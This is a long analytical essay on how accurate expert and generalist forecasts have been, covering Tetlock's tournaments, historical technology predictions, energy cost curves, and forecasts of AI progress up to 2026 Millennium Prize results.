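Political scientists might be a poor test of expertise, since so much in politics depends on accident. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 different arrangements, some involving changes in pay and others psychological nudges. Among the academics, accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar experiments. As a group, the academics predicted the results more closely than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 arrangements.

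Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether professionals can tell who among them is good. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, frog biology and weeds. The participants introduced themselves, rated how well they and each of the others would estimate quantities from sources such as unpublished experiments, and then made the estimates. They agreed closely about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even in groups where most people had just met and had each spoken for about a minute. Colleagues generally gave higher ratings to people with longer experience.

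The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The link between a person's status and their accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after the group discussed the questions. But each workshop had at most 25 participants and ten questions, too few to reliably detect any but a strong link, and in most workshops the higher-rated people were slightly more accurate. It is therefore fairer to call status a weak signal than a worthless one. Burgman and colleagues argue that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Performance weighting builds on that idea by giving forecasters influence in proportion to their accuracy on test questions.

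A later exercise about the Great Barrier Reef produced a similar result. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear differences in performance by title, age or employer among 76 participants. But the 54 who had published at least one technical report or paper appeared to be better calibrated than the 22 who had published none.

Cancer researchers did much worse when they predicted whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments on mice. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts from 138 experts. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would produce a statistically significant result and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original. Neither happened in any of the five experiments with known results.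 The experts' average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

The researchers whose own work was closest to an experiment forecast its result slightly less accurately than the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Those with a high h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it, did better. But all five experiments failed, so pessimistic forecasters scored well, and the study can't show whether the better scorers could tell a sound experiment from an unsound one or simply trusted their colleagues less. Benjamin and colleagues also describe earlier work in which economists' forecasts of repeat experiments correlated with the results, but psychologists' did not.

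General skill at evaluating evidence may help more than expertise in the topic. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between participants' accuracy and their education, publications or experience, but it did find a moderate link with numeracy and self-rated knowledge of statistics. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise. These results came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated.

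### Where specialists do better

Weather forecasters stay well calibrated partly because they get good feedback. Burgman and colleagues add that everyone knows which forecaster made a prediction, so the right person learns from the result.

Specialists have also done well on a subject with almost no feedback. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 people which of about twenty countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 had worked on nuclear weapons for a good part of their careers or had written about them. The last forecasts fell due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The specialists did better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others.

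Murphy's formula shows that the specialists did better because they were much better at telling which countries would go nuclear. They scored 0.046 for discrimination and the others only 0.023, while both groups were very well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.002 and 0.003. India, Pakistan and North Korea did go nuclear, and the specialists' 25-year forecasts for these countries averaged between 71% and 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from the others. The specialists also gave Taiwan 1%, while the others gave it 7%. However, they gave Iran 52%, and it did not go nuclear.

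The specialists' lead was larger on longer forecasts. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to comments on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) calculate the chance that a forecaster would give a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Between the five-year and 25-year questions, it fell from 98% to 97% for the specialists and from 93% to 89% for the others.

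Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock had asked the 1997 group which countries' borders would change, and the nine specialists scored 0.097 while the others scored 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise should help most when the causes of an event are neither so regular that anyone can predict it nor so irregular that nobody can. A country needs certain technology and a government that wants the bomb before it can go nuclear, so specialists know what to look for, but borders change for too many different reasons. Burgman and colleagues cite a similar pattern in earlier research, where experts beat novices on problems of middling difficulty but not on very simple or very complex ones.

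This evidence is suggestive at best. The specialists' success depends on three countries and fifteen people, and Tetlock and his co-authors accept that it could be a fluke, because specialists will eventually beat generalists on some topic by chance if enough topics are compared. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that specialist knowledge never improves a long-range forecast.

### What the tournaments don't test

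Critics say that tournaments like IARPA's were bound to favour generalists. Most questions covered only the next few months, and the organisers chose ones whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Over a few months, someone who reads the news every day and adjusts promptly can do very well. The probability range matters even more for claims about building in space, because it largely excluded questions that a specialist can settle outright. If a physicist can show that a design breaks the laws of thermodynamics, for example, the right probability is close to zero, so the organisers would never have included the question.

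Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs had already complained about short horizons. They said that individual events are hard to predict but the long-term direction of the world is clear. Tetlock answered that they disagreed about that direction, so only a few of them could be right. Superforecasters and domain experts later forecast questions about the coming decades in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but most of those questions have not yet been resolved.

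A tournament with hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects also rewards people who are fairly good at everything. A specialist who answers only the six questions in her own field has too short a record for anyone to judge. A fairer test would have enough specialists and generalists answer the same questions within one field, but the studies that come closest to this are small.

Generalists also get some of their facts from specialists. A superforecaster who estimates whether a country will test a nuclear bomb reads what inspectors and nuclear engineers have found, and nobody has held a tournament in which generalists had to work without such material. Evidence from AI forecasting shows how much this could matter. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built an AI system that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. They found that the quality of its forecasts depended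 closely on the quality of its news searches, which relied on facts other people had discovered and written down. So when a generalist beats a specialist, the generalist was better at turning the available facts into a probability, but the specialist may have supplied some of those facts.

Tetlock largely agrees with this division of labour. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting which of those futures will happen.

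### Where the gain levels off

Menand quotes Tetlock's book in *Everybody's an Expert*: "We reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly." Tetlock saw no reason to think that contributors to leading journals read an emerging situation any better than journalists or attentive readers of the New York Times.

In politics, forecasters seem to need about as much knowledge as an attentive reader has. The Berkeley undergraduates knew less than that and did badly, while Tetlock's experts knew far more and gained little from the extra knowledge. The publications in the reef exercise may point to a similar threshold in science, though one small difference can't establish where it lies. The nuclear specialists kept benefiting from knowledge well beyond that level. How much additional knowledge helps seems to depend on the subject, particularly on whether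 its causes are regular enough to learn.

Once people know enough to follow a field, practice at forecasting may improve their forecasts more than further study. Arb suspects that expertise, some basic training in forecasting and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters, but gives this only a 33% chance. It gives a 40% chance that competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting would be a better choice than generalists for questions about machine learning.

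Tetlock and colleagues propose giving generalists a checklist, like those surgeons and pilots use, to test how much of specialists' advantage this gives them. For nuclear weapons, the list might cover whether a state has the technology and the money, and whether its leaders think a bomb is worth the sanctions. If generalists with the list forecast as well as specialists, most of the specialists' advantage would lie in knowing which questions to ask. The researchers expect a checklist to be much less useful for forecasts about borders. An engineer could probably write a good one for cooling a data centre in orbit, but it is hard to see who could write one for what customers will pay for computing in 2040.

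## How accurate have long-range forecasts of technology been?

People in the 1960s made many forecasts about the year 2000, which we can now check. The best known come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank that Kahn co-founded. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century.

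Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts grade the list's 100 predictions. Each expert gave a prediction 1 or 2 if it had come true, 3 if it hadn't happened yet but might, and 4 or 5 if it was plainly wrong. A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45 passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Good ideas with dates that were too early also failed, so the failures are not all equally bad.

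Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that one could responsibly argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation arriving in time, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the first hundred innovations above 83%, because they gave odds equivalent to 17–83% for a second list of "less likely" ones. If they had given 90% to every item, their Brier score would have been 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. In their defence, they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and some items are so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened.

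### Why hit rates range from 14% to 76%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes for their effect on forecast accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate overall. But experts' forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, so experts seem better at judging whether something will happen, while quantitative methods seem better for estimating when.

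A forecast succeeded only if the event happened and the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time, compared with 14% for longer ones, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts a wider margin.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists graded each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

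Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. A 1996 forecast of a weapon that appeared in 2004 was therefore correct, but it would have failed under the earlier rule because the weapon arrived too soon. They also deleted qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. Their list also contains contradictory forecasts, as one author said aircraft would not carry laser weapons and two others said they would.

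Kott and Perconti also mention a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out to be right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

In all the larger studies, forecasts about computers were more accurate than those about other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as vehicles and guns. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend. Most claims about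 building in space concern physical technologies, where forecasts have been less accurate.

### Strict and lenient marking

The consultancy Arb scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. It did the work for Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, whose *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of the share correct. The last column below shows the share if they all count as wrong.

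| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving these out | Share right, counting these as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky chose these three because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, which avoids selecting forecasters for their success. He calls their overall record mediocre but not hopeless. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. On predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky has an interest in the answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history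 and wants to reply to people who dismiss all long-range forecasts.

The software engineer Dan Luu replied that Karnofsky had been too generous. He argued that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb had marked some statements as right that could hardly have been wrong, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. The objection is fair, though the last column of the table is slightly too strict, since it counts some ambiguous cases as wrong.

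Luu also scored other forecasters himself, starting from Wikipedia's list of futurists. None of those with enough clear predictions to score did better than 10%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be 86% accurate, and a business partner cited a list of his predictions in support. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. For example, Kurzweil predicted that phones would translate conversations by the early 2000s. A generous scorer might accept an early prototype, but Luu required a phone that worked.

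The better forecasters that Luu found knew one industry deeply. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made predictions about computing, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s described the coming internet very well. But Luu admits that he chose these people from memory because he thought they had done well, so this is only weak evidence that domain knowledge helps.

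### Why most old forecasts teach so little

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much more useful because anyone can check it against the actual figure, which was about 370.

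Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is seldom a baseline for their hit rates either. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell whether a 45% hit rate shows skill at predicting unlikely innovations or poor judgement about fairly obvious ones. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser paid the team that did the 2013 analysis for a further study, but found its results difficult to learn from too.

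### Experts against trend lines on energy costs

Cost forecasts are easier to score because costs are numbers and people keep records of them. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of forecasting what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Expert elicitation asks specialists for a best guess and a range, while the model-based method extends past trends statistically. If forecasters are well calibrated, the true cost should fall between their 5% and 95% estimates nine times in ten. The actual costs fell outside the experts' ranges much more often than outside the models'.

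For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research institute involved in the work. The models came closer than the experts on five of the six. But the sample is small, the technologies are related and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, so the researchers warn against concluding that models are usually more accurate.

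Wind experts also underestimated how far costs would fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that the future costs experts predicted in 2020 were half those predicted in 2015. Fear of embarrassment may be one reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that much in a decade.

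Some of the models use an experience curve, which shows how a product gets cheaper as people make more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number ever made tends to cut the cost by a constant percentage. If that percentage is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is (1 − *r*)ⁿ times the original. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) puts *r* at 20.2% for solar modules between 1975 and 2019. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in total production, would leave 0.798¹⁰, or about 10%, of the original cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, using earlier data to predict known later costs, and found that Wright's rule did best.

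The curve links cost to production, not time, so a forecaster still has to guess how fast people will buy the product. The percentage drop per doubling can also change. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell by 17% per doubling during the Cold War and by about 44% afterwards. Over ten doublings, the first rate would reduce the cost to 16% of the original and the second to 0.3%.

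Domain experts can still help forecast costs if someone asks them how complex a technology is, which they can judge much better than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and how much customisation it needs. Analysts then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar traits. When researchers tested the method on wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs.

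### The famous denials

People who distrust experts often mention three scientists who dismissed something shortly before it happened. The three scientists' claims were narrower than the popular versions suggest.

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, has a reputation for declaring flight impossible around the time the Wright brothers first flew, in December 1903. In his essay *The Outlook for the Flying-Machine*, he wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. He allowed that new discoveries might change this, but his forecast was still wrong because the Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which were already known.

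Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that used far more energy than they released, because physicists fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed. He was right about that method, but physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later.

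Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" in January 1956, when he arrived in Britain to become Astronomer Royal. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year. Woolley objected mainly to the cost, which he thought no one would ever pay, and he thought astronomers would learn more from better telescopes. He misjudged how much governments would spend in the Cold War, a question outside his expertise in astronomy.

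Only Rutherford was an expert on the question he answered. Newcomb and Woolley were astronomers who gave opinions on engineering and government spending, so their mistakes are better examples of epistemic trespassing than of experts failing in their own field.

Clarke used cases like these in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, which contains what people now call Clarke's first law. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Asimov later added that scientists who reject an idea are probably right if the public enthusiastically supports it.

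Famous mistakes can't show how often scientists are wrong. Suppose eminent scientists have called 1,000 proposals impossible and were right about 980 of them, many of which were perpetual-motion machines. If people remember only the other 20, they will think scientists are always wrong about such things, when the error rate is 2%. To measure the real rate, someone would have to list these judgements before knowing which were right.

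A list of doubts that proved correct would be just as misleading. Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, but Luu points out that he mostly took the cautious side against people with extreme views, a strategy that can't identify a big change until it is already very likely.

Clarke's law also has a built-in advantage. A single working machine can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but waiting can never disprove a claim that something is possible, because the claim gives no date.

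### Fusion power and the opposite mistake

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release this energy in a controlled way within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, and John Cockcroft, the head of the laboratory, said he was 90% certain. They had to withdraw the claim within months. Clarke suggested in 1960 that factories might be using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea before the end of the century. Karnofsky lists this prediction among Clarke's misses, and no fusion plant was supplying a grid in 2000.

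Fusion researchers can reply that governments never gave them enough money. A 1976 US plan set out several levels of funding. It projected a demonstration reactor in about 1990 at the highest level and none at all at the lowest, and later budgets were closer to the lowest. But anyone who forecasts a date is also forecasting the funding, and some well-funded projects have been late too. When the members of ITER, a huge experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start it up in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034, eighteen years after the original start-up date, although with a more complete machine than the first plan had for that stage.

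The National Ignition Facility in California was also late. Its scientists aimed to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than their lasers delivered to it. They planned to do this by 2012 but first succeeded in December 2022, when the pellet released 3.15 megajoules from the 2.05 delivered. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far short of what a power plant would need.

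Fye and colleagues studied a proper sample of forecasts and found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but gives computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. Fusion can't show how often experts are too optimistic, because people talk about it precisely because it is late.

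### Different questions, different errors

So a listener can't correct a predicted date just by adding ten years. Without a good trend to extend, it is safer to widen the range of dates in both directions.

Cost forecasts may be easier to correct. Experts overestimated the cost of solar power, but factories make solar panels in enormous numbers, so there were many chances to improve them. A huge one-off project offers few such chances, and the estimated cost of the ITER fusion reactor has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. One project can't establish a rule, but it helps to ask whether a claim about building in space involves mass production or a one-off project. A constellation of identical satellites is more like solar panels, while the first factory on the Moon would be more like ITER.

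Scientists seem most likely to be wrong about feasibility when they call something impossible only because they can't think of a method. Rutherford's physics was sound, but he didn't know about fission.

Forecasts of adoption can fail even when the technology works and is affordable. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Renewable energy costs fell faster than experts expected, but its use spread more slowly, which Quartz attributes to politics and opposition from established energy companies. Patrick Dixon, one of the futurists whose predictions Luu graded, was roughly right about how cheap telephone lines would become. He concluded that households would have lots of lines, but many people gave up their only landline for a mobile phone.

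## Who has been right about AI progress?

People who have forecast AI in the 2020s have given many probabilities that can be scored, whereas the forecasters of the 1960s gave almost none. The most direct comparison of experts with generalists comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It was organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, who answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the questions concern human extinction and won't have answers for decades, but 38 of the 172 had known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

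Superforecasters and experts working in their own domain were almost equally accurate on those 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the third percentile of the participants.

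Individual participants could not beat either of two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence about who can foresee a sudden change like the one in AI.

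### Four surprises

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

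| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Their logarithmic scores are 2.60 and 1.55. Lower is better on both measures, so the experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but they were still very wrong. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

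The last column gives the factor by which each result should multiply the odds that the experts' probabilities are a better guide to AI than the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65, and a listener who started with even odds should end up 98% confident in the experts. But all four results have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one question with a typical factor of 2.8, she should be only 74% confident.

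The experts may have led on AI because specialists expect more of technology in their own field, rather than because they knew more about AI. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, and there they did worse. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

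The next test of these forecasts comes in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm this by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%.

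### An earlier warning

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH once. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, over the next four years. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, three years earlier than they had expected.

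The forecasts for the other benchmarks were closer. The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU in the first year, and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos, and slightly slower on classifying pictures altered to fool the model.

Steinhardt wrote that he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have expected even slower progress. A domain expert therefore did worse than a crowd of mostly non-specialists. The 2022 tournament opened in the month of Minerva's result, so its participants could have seen how wrong the earlier forecasts were before they finished their own, but they still raised their expectations too little.

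### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a larger group the same kind of question every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also answer the questions.

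LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three surveys, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave similar answers. The experts differed much more from the heads of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by some date between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance to the scenario closest to those predictions, in which AI can compete with the best human minds and surpass them by the end of 2030, and a 28% chance to one in which AI improves little beyond its 2025 level. In December 2030, a panel of experts will vote on which scenario came true.

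Some of LEAP's short-range forecasts have already failed. At the end of 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, so solving a few more raised the score a lot. A commenter pointed out that earlier models had each solved one problem, and three between them. The new model solved five, only two more than that combined total.

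### One year away, or very far away?

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, though individuals differed widely. For 2040, a tenth of the experts said 95% or more and another tenth said 10% or less.

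The panellists could consult two well-placed people who had said opposite things that year. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might do so within "a year or year and a half". People later learned that he meant Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In June Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

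Panellists with high forecasts often treated Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. They also disagreed about what the Olympiad result meant. One mathematician said the Olympiad gives gifted teenagers an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, but a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Other sceptics argued that language models could only apply known methods, and that solving a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of AI.

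OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September 2026, fourteen months after the Olympiad gold. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The agents proved that under a smooth force, a vortex can spiral inward and speed up without limit in a finite time, so the motion does not always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked on it in parallel. They took 88 hours, and a different model took another 17 to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

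Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and comes with millions of lines of Lean code.

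Bridson gave no date, but the solution came only fifteen months after he called it "very far away". Hassabis was much closer. His eighteen months ended in July 2026, two months before the solution, which would have been close enough under the rule that Fye and colleagues used to score technology forecasts. He was still wrong about who would find the solution, since a rival company did. Hassabis had a stake in the outcome and Bridson is an eminent mathematician, so a listener who went by incentives alone would have trusted the wrong one.

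Forecasters on the website Metaculus had been moving in the wrong direction. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects predictions of when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median prediction was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, it had moved two years later, to December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the journal requirement makes any predicted date later. A larger group of 182 did better on an easier question, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* In January 2025 they gave a 58% chance that a human or machine would solve another of the problems by then.

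### Who could have seen it coming?

OpenAI's researchers did not expect their model to solve a Millennium Prize problem, although they knew it better than anyone outside the company could have. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems, and set its agents to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents solved Navier-Stokes four days after they began.

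Specialists in fluid equations knew something that most AI researchers probably didn't, which was that the problem had become much easier to attack. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) tells how two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a new method of building such breakdowns layer by layer. By 2023 they had made it work for a simpler set of equations, but only with a force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. What remained was to find a similar construction with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents and a separate team, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, both relied heavily on the Madrid method. (Buckmaster has also asked whether OpenAI's models learned from his team's use of its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it could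 not rule out that anonymised data had helped improve its models.)

So this was a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense. A good forecast had to combine one person's knowledge of how fast AI was improving with another's knowledge of how close mathematicians were to a solution. Some of LEAP's optimists chose Navier–Stokes for the wrong reason. They thought it would suit AI because a computer could explore the equations numerically. Numerical work was the usual approach, but the Madrid method does not use computers.

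The sceptics' argument from base rates had a similar weakness. They noted that mathematicians had solved one of seven problems in 25 years, which suggests perhaps a one in five chance that somebody would solve another in the next five years. That would be a sensible starting point if the people and tools stayed the same. But a base rate from before a new tool arrives can't include the tool's effect, so the forecaster also needs to know how good the tool is.

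### A correct forecast that may count as wrong

According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's question about whether AI will solve a problem resolves as "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution by an AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably essential to the solution. If there is no credible report by the deadline, the question resolves as "no".

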